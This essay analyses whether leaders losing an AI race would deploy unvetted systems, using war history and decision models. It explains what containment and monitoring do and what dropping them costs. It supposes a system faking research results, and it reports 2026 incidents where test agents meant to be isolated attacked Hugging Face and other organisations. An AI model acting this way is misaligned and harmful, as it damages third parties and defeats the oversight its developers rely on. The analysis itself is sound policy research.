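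| Who is deciding | Cost of defeat (e) | Acceptable added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leader who can retire safely | 0.1 | 2.2% |
| The country | 0.3 | 8.6% |
| Leader who fears prison or death | 0.7 | 47% |

If the added risk is 20 per cent, the endangered leader deploys the system even though the country would be better off if he didn't. Deployment raises the country's expected harm by 0.08 and lowers his own by the same amount. He is gambling for resurrection whenever the added risk is between 8.6 and 47 per cent. Below 8.6 per cent, the country would make the same choice, so his private motives do no harm.

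The leader who can retire safely may be too cautious. If the added risk is 5 per cent, the country would gain from deployment, but he refuses because he personally loses so little by coming second. Downs and Rocke also wanted citizens to be able to deter overly passive leaders like him. Citizens who want a leader to share their attitude to risk therefore need defeat to be about as bad for him as it is for them. Making his retirement as comfortable as possible could lead him to refuse risks they would accept.

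Few leaders care only about themselves. If the endangered leader gives equal weight to his own fate and the country's, his loss from defeat falls to 0.5 and the highest risk of catastrophe he would accept falls to 20 per cent. That is still more than twice what the country would accept.

### Whether falling behind would cost a leader his office

An AI race might not end in a way that everyone can recognise, as a war usually does. If a rival's systems are somewhat better than a country's own, the country's economy may grow a little more slowly and its armed forces may lose some of their advantage, but voters might care more about prices or hospitals. A leader in that position has no personal reason to accept an extraordinary risk.

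A leader would be in more danger of losing office if defeat in the AI race were sudden and public, for instance if a rival announced that it had built superintelligence and then demonstrated it. But even a public humiliation does not always force a leader from office. After the Soviet Union alarmed Americans by putting the first satellite into orbit in 1957, President Eisenhower served out his term.

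If the rival gained a decisive advantage, it might be able to remove the leader, whatever his own citizens thought. He would then lose a great deal, but so would the country if it faced foreign rule. His losses are more likely to be much larger than the country's if the rival insists on his removal but otherwise treats the country mildly, or if voters are furious about a setback that does them little lasting harm.

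Whether people blame him also depends on how the country fell behind. In a dissertation on civil wars between 1980 and 2010, Prorok found that leaders who bore responsibility for a war were more likely than others to be punished when it went badly, and less likely to end it or make concessions. A presentation published by the National Academies argues that a leader's most important supporters can usually work out who is to blame, especially on security.

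A president who takes office when the country is already two years behind can blame his predecessors. He would find that much harder if he had cancelled the national AI programme or promised voters that the country would win. Leaders who describe the race as decisive may therefore be making defeat worse for themselves. A new leader who never made that promise could find it easier to accept second place, just as a new wartime leader can make peace in a war that someone else started.

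A leader can also protect himself more safely by hiding how far behind the country is, much as Kane's officials hid the insolvency of thrifts. A government could point to whichever tests favour its systems and leave the problem to its successor. A general can't hide a collapsed front for long. As long as the gap stays hidden, the leader can keep his office without gambling.

### Dying in a catastrophe and dying after a defeat

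The endangered leader's limit is 47 per cent only if he considers his own execution as bad as a catastrophe. A completely selfish man might, since he dies either way. But a catastrophe could also kill his family, his friends and everyone who might remember him. If he considers it twice as bad as his own execution, defeat becomes half as bad relative to a catastrophe (0.35 instead of 0.7), and his limit falls to about 11 per cent, not far above the country's 8.6.

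Goemans and Fey's model can't capture this difference. In it, the leader values keeping office at 1 and losing it at 0, whatever else happens, so a lost election and the end of humanity would be equally bad for him. This simplification is reasonable for most wars, since the country usually survives when its leader loses office, but it makes little sense for an AI system that might kill everyone.

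The theory fits better if the country would survive the disaster. Suppose an AI system might cripple power grids and banks around the world, the country scores this at 0.8, and the leader would go to prison after either the disaster or a defeat. For a 20-point gain in the chance of winning, the country would accept at most a 12 per cent added risk of the disaster. The leader would accept any risk, because the disaster would leave him no worse off than the defeat he already expects. He is then in the same position as Goemans's losing leader in a mixed regime.

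That conclusion holds only if people would punish him equally for defeat and disaster. They may well be angrier about the disaster. If he inherited the country's lag but personally ordered the deployment, he is much more clearly responsible for the accident than for the defeat. Prorok's findings suggest that this difference could matter a great deal. A leader who expects to lose an election if he falls behind, but to face life in prison if he causes a disaster, has a strong personal reason to wait. By contrast, people may blame a leader who started a losing war whether the defeat is small or large.

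Timing could push a leader toward accepting more risk. Voters might remove him within months of a defeat, whereas a misaligned system might behave well for years before it did serious harm. An elderly leader, or one who expects to leave office soon, may not give much thought to a disaster that he might not live to see or could blame on his successor.

### Elected leaders, party leaderships and personal dictators

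Researchers disagree about whether elected leaders have more or less to lose from a defeat than autocrats. Debs and Goemans argue that war outcomes affect an elected leader's hold on office relatively little, and that he usually fares well after leaving it. This makes it safer for him to make concessions, which they offer as an explanation for why democracies rarely fight each other. Tangerås (2009), in *Democracy, Autocracy and the Likelihood of International Conflict*, assumes instead that citizens can credibly punish an elected leader for a bad result, but not an autocrat. In his model, elected leaders choose their wars more carefully and win more of those they start.

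Both theories imply that democracies should be less likely to fight each other. But in Debs and Goemans's theory, an elected leader who is already losing can settle and retire, while in Tangerås's, the threat of losing office that made him careful at the start now gives him a reason to gamble, as in Downs and Rocke's model.

Goemans and Fey expect a leader who has to satisfy more people to be more willing to take risks when he is losing and more cautious when he is winning, although they leave the question to later research. By their formula, the offensive in the earlier example raises a leader's chance of staying in office from 8 to 46 per cent if he has 200 supporters. With only 20, it raises his chance from 33 to 38 per cent, because a small group is less predictable and even a poor result leaves him some hope. An elected leader's hold on office may therefore depend more heavily on the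 result, but losing office may also do him less harm.

The formula assumes that each supporter decides independently, but the top members of a ruling party know each other and may decide together whether to replace their leader. If they blame him for losing the AI race, they could remove him quickly, so he might have more to fear than an elected president does. But if he has filled the party's upper ranks with people who depend on him, they may not dare to try.

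A dictator who rules personally can control the news and punish critics, so falling moderately behind may hardly threaten him. But a rival with a decisive advantage might depose or kill him while leaving most of his people alive and not much worse off. His loss from defeat could be close to 1 when the country's was 0.3. Of the leaders considered here, he has the clearest personal motive to gamble, provided he expects the rival to use its advantage this way.

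The United States is a democracy, and China, which tightly controls political opposition, looks closer to a dictatorship in Goemans's terms than to a mixed regime. If so, neither of the two main rivals in AI has the kind of regime in which Goemans expects a leader to gamble rather than accept a moderate defeat. This counts against applying his theory directly to an AI race, although a leader's position can change faster than the country's institutions. For example, a president who expects to be prosecuted after leaving office has more to fear than most elected leaders.

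Broad labels can also mislead. Jessica Weeks argued in *Dictators at War and Peace* that dictatorships differ in how warlike they are, depending partly on whether other powerful people can hold the ruler to account. In a roundtable on the book for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Alex Weisiger objected that several dictatorships, including the Persian Gulf monarchies, don't fit neatly into her categories. He also suggested that something outside her theory, such as Communist ideology, might explain some of her findings. This second objection is particularly relevant to China, where the effects of party rule and ideology would be hard to separate.

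### Who else could stop the deployment

Even a leader who wants to gamble needs other people to carry out the order. Ministers, generals, legislators, the company that built the system or the engineers who run it might be able to block it. If all of them have to agree, the person who will accept the least risk decides. For a 20-point gain, a leader at e = 0.7 would accept an added risk of 47 per cent, a defence minister at 0.5 would accept 20 per cent, and a chief scientist at 0.3 would accept 8.6 per cent. Deployment goes ahead only if they all believe the added risk is below 8.6 per cent, which is also the country's limit.

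This protection depends on the others having less to lose from defeat than the leader does. A minister who would go to prison with him may be just as keen to gamble. A company might object to an unsafe deployment because it fears liability and damage to its reputation, but if it expects to go bankrupt once the rival wins, it may press the government to hurry. Engineers can find other jobs, so the risk they would accept may be closer to what the country would accept. But they may also be more convinced than anyone else that the system is safe, because they built it.

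People with a veto also need to know what they are voting on. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) points out that groups make most foreign policy decisions, and argues that the balance of experience between a leader and his advisers affects the risks they take in war. Nobody has experience of deploying superintelligence, so a cabinet would have to rely on the few specialists who understand the test results. A leader who controls access to those specialists could present a 20 per cent risk as a 2 per cent one. A legislature that learns about a secret programme only after deployment has no chance to object.

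Finally, a leader may be able to replace anyone who refuses. In Germany, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg resisted unrestricted submarine warfare until the generals insisted on it, and one member of parliament wrote in his diary that the chancellor would soon lose his post unless he gave way. If the chief scientist and the defence minister can keep their jobs only by agreeing, their lower limits no longer constrain the leader, who can accept any added risk up to 47 per cent.

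## What losing leaders did in past wars

The German generals who overruled Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg in January 1917 knew they were taking an enormous risk. They wanted submarines to sink every ship near the British Isles without warning, including neutral ships, and they expected the United States to declare war in response. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) collects a German parliamentary report on the decision and the memoirs of several men involved in it. The men wrote their memoirs after the defeat, when they had reputations to protect, but the navy's calculations from the time survive.

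### The odds Germany's navy gave

Germany's armies were holding at the end of 1916, but its enemies had more people, money and supplies, and Britain's naval blockade was depriving Germans of food and fuel. In *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare (December 22, 1916)*, Admiral Holtzendorff (1916), the head of the naval staff, told Field Marshal Hindenburg that the war had to be decided before the autumn of 1917, or it would exhaust all sides and end disastrously for Germany.

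Holtzendorff estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, and fear to keep away at least two-fifths of the 3 million tons that belonged to neutral countries. After five months, Britain would have lost about 4.2 million tons, or 39 per cent of the total. The world grain harvest had been poor, so he thought hunger would force Britain to ask for peace before the next harvest. To finish in time, the campaign had to start by 1 February.

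Germany could also have carried on with a more limited campaign. Its submarines were already sinking about 400,000 tons a month while sparing many ships, and continuing at that rate would have cut British traffic by about 18 per cent over the same five months. Holtzendorff thought this was too little to make Britain give in. The unrestricted campaign would roughly double the pressure on Britain but bring war with America. He expected that war to do Germany little harm, because there were too few ships to bring many American troops across the Atlantic. He described success as guaranteed and gave no odds of failure.

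Bethmann recalled in his memoirs that in 1915 the navy had promised to make Britain yield in six weeks, and in 1916 in six months at most. In March 1916 he had persuaded the Kaiser to refuse an unrestricted campaign, arguing that Germany had too few submarines and would be accepting a certain break with America for a very doubtful chance of success.

By January 1917 Germany had more submarines, and its defeat of Romania had freed troops to guard against neutral neighbours. Hindenburg and his deputy, General Ludendorff, now led the army and were enormously popular. Ludendorff warned the government that Germany would lose without an unrestricted submarine campaign. On 8 January, the military chiefs agreed to seek a new chancellor if Bethmann would not cooperate. At a meeting of about half an hour the next day, Bethmann told the Kaiser that nobody could prove the campaign would succeed or fail,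 and that failure would bring the worst possible end, but he did not advise against it.

Whether this was a bad bet for Germany depends partly on whether it could have had a tolerable peace instead. President Wilson was trying to mediate, and the Pope had reported that Germany's enemies might negotiate if Germany disclosed its terms, especially on Belgium, which it occupied. But at the army's insistence, the government removed a pledge about restoring Belgium from its reply to Wilson. When Wilson renewed his offer in late January, some submarines had already sailed, and Chancellor Bethmann was told they could not be recalled. Six of the seven members of the parliamentary inquiry later concluded that peace talks had been possible, although they acknowledged the benefit of hindsight. Bethmann doubted that Wilson could have obtained terms Germany would accept.

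The navy was right about how much shipping it could sink. According to the historian Holger Herwig, submarines sank 540,000 tons in February, reached the target of 600,000 in March and sank 841,118 in April. But Britain did not respond as Holtzendorff had expected. It grouped merchant ships into protected convoys, rationed food and fought on. The United States entered the war on 6 April.

Suppose ordinary Germans would have rated a compromise peace at 0.4, on a scale from 0 for victory to 1 for total defeat. If that peace was available, the campaign was worthwhile for them only if its chance of success was above 60 per cent. A ruler who expected a compromise to ruin him as surely as total defeat would have accepted any chance of success.

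### What the rulers feared at home

Goemans believes Germany's rulers were in roughly that position. In the University of Rochester's *Why did the US enter World War I?*, he describes a ruling alliance of landowners and industrialists that needed victory and its spoils to keep its supporters loyal. Otherwise, he says, it would have faced a revolution like Russia's. He thinks the submarine campaign was "very likely to hurt them in the long run" but was the only way they saw to win.

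Goemans's book *War and Punishment* examines how Germany, Russia, France and Britain changed their war aims during the First World War. If a government has to reward its people for their suffering, it may demand more as the war becomes bloodier, even as its chances of winning fall. Goemans argues that Germany did this.

This explanation of the 1917 decision is plausible but hard to confirm. The rulers remembered the Russian uprising of 1905, but they cannot have had Russia's 1917 revolution in mind, because it began two months after the decision. The recorded arguments from January are mostly about ships, harvests and troops. Bethmann comes closest to describing domestic pressure when he writes that the people would not have accepted a meagre peace while their heroes promised a quick victory. However, rulers rarely write down that they are endangering the country to save themselves, so the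 lack of such a statement does not disprove the explanation.

Russia left the war in March 1918, and Germany moved dozens of divisions to the west. Germany could have offered to withdraw from Belgium while it was in this strong position. Instead, Ludendorff attacked on 21 March, hoping to win before American troops arrived in force. Prince Max of Baden, who became chancellor that October, recalled in his memoirs that he had asked Ludendorff what would happen if the offensive failed, and that Ludendorff had replied that Germany would have to perish.

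The German army advanced about 40 miles in places but did not break its opponents, and it used up its best troops. At the end of September, the generals told the Kaiser that the war was lost.

A government with no private motive might also have attacked before the Americans arrived, because waiting would have made its position worse. The refusal to give up Belgium is stronger evidence for Goemans's account, because it ruled out an alternative that might have served the country better. But the men who chose the gamble did not all have the same reason to fear defeat. The Kaiser lost his throne and went into exile. Ludendorff fled to Sweden but returned within months, and German voters elected Hindenburg president in 1925.

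### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 was also a long shot, but it is harder to connect to one leader's fate. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. After it occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off most of its oil. Japan's stocks would last about two years at most, and Washington wanted Japanese troops out of China before normal trade resumed. Japan's leaders could accept a humiliating retreat or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and fight a country with far greater industrial power.

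Japan's leaders knew their odds in a war with the United States were poor. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned the prime minister, Prince Konoe, that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. In the summer of 1941, young officials at the government's Total War Research Institute simulated a war and predicted defeat. According to Konoe, his war minister, General Tojo, told him that a man must sometimes jump with his eyes closed from the high platform of Kyoto's Kiyomizu temple.

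Konoe resigned in October and suffered no punishment for it, so he did not have to start a war to protect himself. Tojo replaced him, but ministers and military chiefs made the decision together over several months, with the emperor's approval. The decision was therefore closer to a state's gamble than a leader's. Many of those involved thought that without oil, Japan would have to obey the Americans, and that its chances in a war would shrink every month.

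Private interests also influenced the decision. The army would have lost prestige and power if it had abandoned China after years of heavy casualties, and nationalist officers had murdered several politicians during the 1930s. After the war, Emperor Hirohito said he would have faced a coup if he had blocked the decision. An institution, like an endangered leader, can have more to lose from retreat than the country does. Replacing the prime minister does not help if his successor has to satisfy the same army.

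### Losing governments that made peace

By August 1945, Japan had lost its navy, most of its merchant ships and much of its largest cities. The army still hoped to inflict such heavy losses on an American invasion that Washington would offer better terms. That plan looks very much like gambling for resurrection, since it risked hundreds of thousands more Japanese lives for a small chance of better terms, which mattered most to the people in charge. Even after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, only three of the six leading ministers and commanders wanted to surrender if the emperor could keep his throne. The other three still insisted on further conditions.

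Hirohito broke the deadlock by choosing surrender. Soviet entry into the war had ended his government's hope that Moscow would arrange a compromise, and the atomic bombs had shown that America could destroy cities without invading. He also had some hope of keeping his throne, because the American reply did not demand its abolition. A small group of officers tried to prevent the surrender by seizing the palace, but senior commanders refused to join them.

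Fear of revolution encouraged Japan's leaders to make peace, whereas in Goemans's account it encouraged Germany's to keep fighting. Konoe warned the emperor in February 1945 that defeat was certain, that a communist revolution would threaten the throne more than defeat itself, and that continuing the war made revolution more likely. Whether a frightened ruler fights on therefore depends on which course he thinks will protect him. Even so, Japan fought on for more than a year after July 1944, when the loss of Saipan brought Tokyo within range of American bombers and Tojo resigned.

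Finland stopped fighting sooner. It had joined Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941, and in June 1944 a huge Soviet offensive drove its army back. President Ryti needed German weapons, so he gave Hitler's government a personal promise not to make a separate peace. The Finns then halted the offensive. Ryti resigned on 1 August, parliament made Marshal Mannerheim president, and Mannerheim told the Germans that his predecessor's promise did not bind him. Finland signed an armistice in September.

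The harsh terms required Finland to give up territory, pay reparations and drive out the German troops on its soil. But it kept its independence and its elected government, so fighting on risked far more than making peace. Mannerheim had commanded the army throughout the war and bore some responsibility, but he could disown Ryti's promise and never stood trial. A Finnish court later sentenced Ryti to ten years in prison, of which he served only part.

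Replacing the foreign minister may also help end a losing war. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) find that interstate wars ending in defeat are shorter when governments replace their foreign ministers. They suggest that a leader can blame the minister for the failure and concede without ruining himself. They test whether the war ends sooner, but not whether the leader escapes punishment. A government that has already decided to make peace may also appoint a new minister to negotiate it, in which case the decision caused the replacement.

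### Nerve agents that Germany did not use

The closest wartime parallel is Germany's nerve agents, a dangerous technology that the losing side chose not to use. German chemists discovered tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938. Both disrupt the signals that control muscles, including the breathing muscles. The regime made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, and the Allies had nothing comparable. Yet Germany never used it in battle, even as Soviet troops closed in on Berlin.

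Hitler's restraint was not humanitarian, since his regime was murdering millions of people, many of them with poison gas. He expected to die if he lost, and in March 1945 he ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry and transport. He seems to have had as strong a reason to gamble as any leader could have.

Hitler probably refrained from using gas mainly because of how he expected the Allies to respond. In 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies probably knew about nerve agents and could make more of them than Germany. Ambros was wrong about the nerve agents, but the Allies did hold large stocks of older poison gases. Churchill had publicly threatened to retaliate if Germany used gas, and Allied bombers could reach German cities far more easily than German bombers could reach Allied ones. The German army also relied on horses, which were hard to protect from gas. Hitler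 therefore had little reason to think gas would improve his chances.

Under the decision rule, a gamble that does not improve the chance of winning justifies no added risk. This explains Hitler's restraint better than concern for the country does. By the time he had nothing left to lose, Germany lacked the aircraft for large gas attacks. Some of his circle still wanted to use gas. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later claimed he had obstructed its production, although he had good reason to make himself look better. Other evidence confirms that Speer and many local officials disobeyed the order to destroy Germany's industry, so Hitler could not count on people to carry out an order they considered suicidal.

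The parallel with AI is limited. Germany held back at least partly because it expected the Allies to hold back too. A trailing state cannot count on such restraint in the race Tan describes, where the rival deploys its own system anyway. Hitler also knew that the Allies could bomb German cities, whereas a leader may dismiss warnings about misaligned AI.

### What statistical studies find

Researchers have compared many leaders to avoid relying on a few memorable cases. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans studied more than 80 years of international conflict, as well as Central American leaders between 1848 and 1918. They found that leaders who fear a coup or revolution, and so have no safe retirement to protect, are more likely to start a conflict than leaders who expect to lose office in a regular way, such as through an election.

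Without that distinction, insecurity seems to make leaders more peaceful. Chiozza and Goemans found in 2003 that leaders were less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose. In other work, Goemans found that conflict hardly changes a leader's chance of losing office in the regular way but significantly changes the chance of losing it by force. Most insecure leaders do not gamble, just as distressed banks generally took less risk. But these studies are mainly about starting conflicts, and a leader who is already losing one has fewer safe choices.

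Responsibility for the war also matters. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) calls a leader culpable if he was in power when the war began, or if he took over during the war and has a political connection to a culpable predecessor. The old president's deputy would therefore be culpable if he took over, but a new president from the opposition would not. One data set on culpability covers 396 leaders from 291 warring states in 85 wars. If each state entered its war with one leader, the other 105, about a quarter, took over during the war. Researchers can compare these successors with those in power at the start.

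In *Peace at What Price?*, Croco reports that culpable leaders face a significantly higher risk of punishment at home if they fail to win. People also need a way to remove a leader they blame. *War outcomes and leader tenure* considers both conditions and stresses that leaders' vulnerability to removal varies greatly among non-democracies.

Croco also finds that culpable leaders are more likely than others to achieve favourable results. This fits poorly with the theory, because a gamble for resurrection should be bad for the country on average. One possible explanation is that leaders who start wars tend to choose wars they can win, whereas their successors often inherit failing ones. Another is that some culpable leaders are right to fight on because they eventually get better terms.

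Prorok expected culpable leaders in civil wars to produce more extreme outcomes, since a leader who refuses to settle may either recover or lose everything. A mix of favourable results and disasters would fit that prediction. But to show that fighting on was a bad bet for the country, a researcher would need to know what peace terms were available and what chance of success the leader saw at the time. Few governments leave records of this, and it can't be inferred from the length and outcome of wars alone.

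### False optimism and distrust of the enemy

A leader may fight on because he wrongly thinks he will win. Germany's navy looks overconfident, and *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* notes that Ludendorff was still defending the submarine campaign in a book published in 1935. If he and Holtzendorff sincerely believed in a quick victory, they were mistaken rather than gambling. Bethmann's case is different because he doubted the forecast and foresaw disaster if it was wrong, but still let the campaign go ahead.

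The two explanations can also reinforce each other. A leader with too much to lose from defeat will want to believe an admiral who promises victory. The navy's forecasts of six weeks, six months and five months each offered a way to avoid a disappointing peace. The accurate sinking figures may have made the last forecast more persuasive. Similarly, a government might correctly predict an AI system's performance and still be wrong about whether its rival would fall behind.

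It is hard to tell from a leader's later behaviour whether he was mistaken or gambling. A leader who sincerely expected the submarine campaign to make Britain give in by August 1917 should have changed his mind when it did not. But America was already in the war by then. Cancelling the campaign would not have restored Germany's earlier position, so even a leader who recognised his mistake might have continued it.

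Losing leaders may also fight on because they distrust the enemy. Powell's account of unenforceable promises applies here too, since a compromise may be worth little to a losing state if the enemy can use a ceasefire to rebuild and attack again. In *How Wars End* (2009), the political scientist Dan Reiter puts much more weight on this fear than on leaders' private interests, and he links Germany's demands over Belgium to its worries about future security. If those worries were justified, the gamble was less harmful to Germany than Goemans suggests.

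Distrust does not always prevent peace. The Soviet Union had attacked Finland in 1939, so the Finns had good reason to doubt its promises in 1944. They settled anyway because the alternative was probably occupation. Germany's leaders in 1917 had much less evidence that a settlement was impossible, because they had not properly tested what their enemies would accept. Their distrust may have been sincere, but it also let them avoid offering concessions they did not want to make.

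### What wars can tell us about a peacetime race

Peacetime rivalry between nuclear powers resembles an AI race more closely than any of these wars do. In 1962, the Soviet Union had a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and the United States had several times as many that could reach the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted some risk of nuclear war by secretly sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to defend the island and partly to narrow this gap quickly and cheaply. But he was not about to lose power at the time, so this looks more like a trailing state taking a dangerous risk to catch up than a leader trying to save himself.

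Khrushchev agreed to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba less than two weeks after President Kennedy learned of them. In return, the United States promised not to invade and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev could reverse his decision because his government still controlled the missiles. A leader who deployed a misaligned AI system might not be able to reverse that decision, even if his rival offered generous terms.

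Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union's last leader, took no comparable gamble when his country fell behind in the 1980s. As the gap in computing and economic output grew, he chose arms control and let the Soviet Union's eastern European allies break away. Nuclear weapons still protected the country against invasion. The leader of a state losing an AI race might accept defeat for the same reason if the rival's lead left the state's nuclear deterrent intact.

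These cases support the view that leaders who are behind sometimes take terrible risks, and that the terms on offer, the retaliation they expect and the people around them can change their decisions. The cases do not show how often leaders would take such risks in an AI race. Historians remember spectacular gambles better than quiet decisions to accept second place, and most of the statistical evidence concerns leaders whose people were already dying in a war. A trailing state in peacetime would usually have more time to negotiate and less reason to think defeat was final.

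Most of these leaders also faced no danger that their own weapon would destroy everyone, including the enemy. Khrushchev came closest to a worldwide disaster, and he withdrew his missiles from Cuba, but one case is not enough to show that other leaders would do the same.

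## What a trailing state would gain by skipping safety checks

How much a trailing state gains by skipping safety checks depends on which ones it skips. The most obvious saving comes from skipping tests before use. If the results normally take two months, the state could put each new system to work two months sooner. It could also drop containment, the practice of running a system on machines cut off from the internet and other important networks. Containment slows a system down because it needs someone's help to fetch data or software. If the state dropped monitoring, in which people or other programs check what the system does, the system could write and run code faster than anyone can read it. The state could also skip a staged release, in which a few users try the system first, and give the system to every laboratory and military command at once.

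Skipping the tests gives researchers a head start of fixed length. Dropping containment and monitoring can make the system more useful for as long as it runs, so that gain could matter more in a long race. Dropping them also removes the precautions that would limit the damage if the system were misaligned.

People disagree about how much safety rules slow developers down. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that good rules often speed up innovation because companies and investors know what to expect, and points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. That may well be true of ordinary regulation, but a government rushing to catch up wants to save the weeks its engineers spend on tests, and clear rules do not free up that time.

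### Using the system to speed up research

An unvetted system could help most by working on AI research. It could write code, plan experiments and help build its successor, which could then speed up the research further. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this cycle may already be visible, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering.

Consider a state that is four months behind and starts to research 1.5 times as fast as its rival. It gains half a month on the rival every month, so it needs eight months to draw level. By then it has done 12 months' worth of work and the rival has done eight. In general:

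time to draw level = gap ÷ (speed relative to the rival − 1)

| Speed relative to the rival | If four months behind | If eight months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.25 | 16 months | 32 months |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 8 months |

The state might gain some of this speed without skipping the checks. If a vetted version of the system let the state research 1.3 times as fast as its rival, it would close a four-month gap in about 13 months, and skipping the checks would save it only five months.

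The race also has to last long enough for the trailing state to catch up. If the rival is six months from a system that would decide the race, the trailing state still has ten months of work to do at the rival's speed. Working 1.5 times as fast, it would finish in about six months and three weeks, and so lose by about three weeks. This is a problem for the idea of gambling for resurrection, because a leader is likely to feel most desperate when his rival is about to win, and by then a faster research programme may have too little time to help him.

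### What could break the plan

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need advanced chips. Suppose a laboratory spends half its time running experiments and half writing code and planning. If an unvetted system does the coding and planning three times as fast, the whole job takes two-thirds as long, which gives the 1.5-fold speed in the example. But if experiments take three-quarters of the time, the same system makes research only 1.2 times as fast, and a four-month gap takes 20 months to close.

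China has this problem because the United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to it. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese companies have concentrated on open-source models built on "good enough" technology. But a chip shortage need not be crippling. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored almost as well. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and neither figure includes all the experiments before the final training run.

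The system might also fail or sabotage the work. After four months at 1.5 times the rival's speed, the state in the example is only two months behind. If it then discovers that the system has been faking results and has to discard three months of progress, it is five months behind, further than when it started. A misaligned system could do more harm by giving its successor unintended aims. A state that has dropped its tests and monitoring would have difficulty noticing either problem.

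Finally, the rival may speed up too. The trailing state needs to be 1.5 times as fast as its rival, so if AI has already made the rival's researchers 1.5 times as fast as before, the trailing state has to work at 2.25 times the old pace.

The plan succeeds only if the state has enough time and enough chips, its system works, and its rival does not respond. If the state gives each condition an even chance, and the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all four is about 6 per cent. Even if meeting them guaranteed victory, and the state could not win any other way, the decision rule would allow an added catastrophe risk of only about 2.7 per cent at e = 0.3.

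### The gap between China and the United States

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones, but they do not all measure the same thing. Edwards and Emberson's May 2026 analysis for Epoch AI uses a single score that combines many tests to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which their developers keep private. Since January, the best open models had been four months and 8 points behind on average. This is an indirect guide to the gap between the two countries, because many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

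The four-month estimate also favors the open models, because Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was clearly better after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The 8-point gap is similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored higher than GPT-5 from the previous August but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November.

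The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with US models in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek claimed a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which also cites estimates of roughly seven months. Neither CAISI nor DeepSeek is a neutral judge, since CAISI works for one of the rivals and DeepSeek was describing its own product.

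Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can hack, which matters more for cyber operations than a general score does. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

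The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the lag of open models by almost half. It also mentions that the private tests may overstate the lag, because the outside companies that host Chinese models for these tests may run them badly.

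It is unclear whether China is catching up. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability was narrowing, while CFR thinks the overall gap may be widening as American companies use AI to speed up their research. Companies in both countries have released newer models since these tests. Laboratories may also have stronger unreleased systems, which would matter most to a government planning a secret deployment.

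If the high estimate of eight months is right, a trailing state's leader who relies on the low estimate of four could take the gamble with half the time he needs to catch up.

### Using the system in military and cyber operations

A state could also deploy an unvetted system in its armed forces without first catching up in research. The system might choose targets, guide drone swarms or break into enemy networks.

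James Fearon doubts this would help quickly. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that factories still have to produce a drone swarm, however brilliant its design, and an army has to learn to use it. Both involve thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. If building the factories takes two years, getting the design two months earlier makes little difference.

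An unvetted system could make a difference sooner in cyber operations than in physical weapons, because hacking tools don't have to be manufactured. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great deal in the short run if it could disable an enemy's military communications while keeping its own networks free of intrusions, though he does not know whether this is realistic. He also suggests that the fear of hidden intrusions could make both sides slightly more peaceful, because neither could be sure its equipment would work.

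A trailing state would have trouble gaining that kind of advantage. If its system is as good at hacking as the rival's was six months ago, the rival has had six months to find and fix the weaknesses such a system can exploit. The trailing state might still do damage by attacking first or more recklessly, but an unvetted system could also attack a hospital or a neutral country and start a conflict the state did not want.

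### The 2026 incidents and the cost of stopping

OpenAI's agents did something similar on a small scale in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to METR's report on the incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A state that had dropped containment and monitoring might take far longer to find out, or might never find out.

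OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* in September. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it described pausing its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

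These pauses were short compared with the gap between the two countries. If a two-week pause stopped all of a country's progress, it would cut a four-month lead to three and a half months. The real loss was probably smaller, because each company paused only some of its work and American competitors carried on. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again, and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. An open-ended pause like this could shrink the lead much more. If every leading American company stopped for four months while Chinese companies continued at their usual speed, a four-month lead would disappear.

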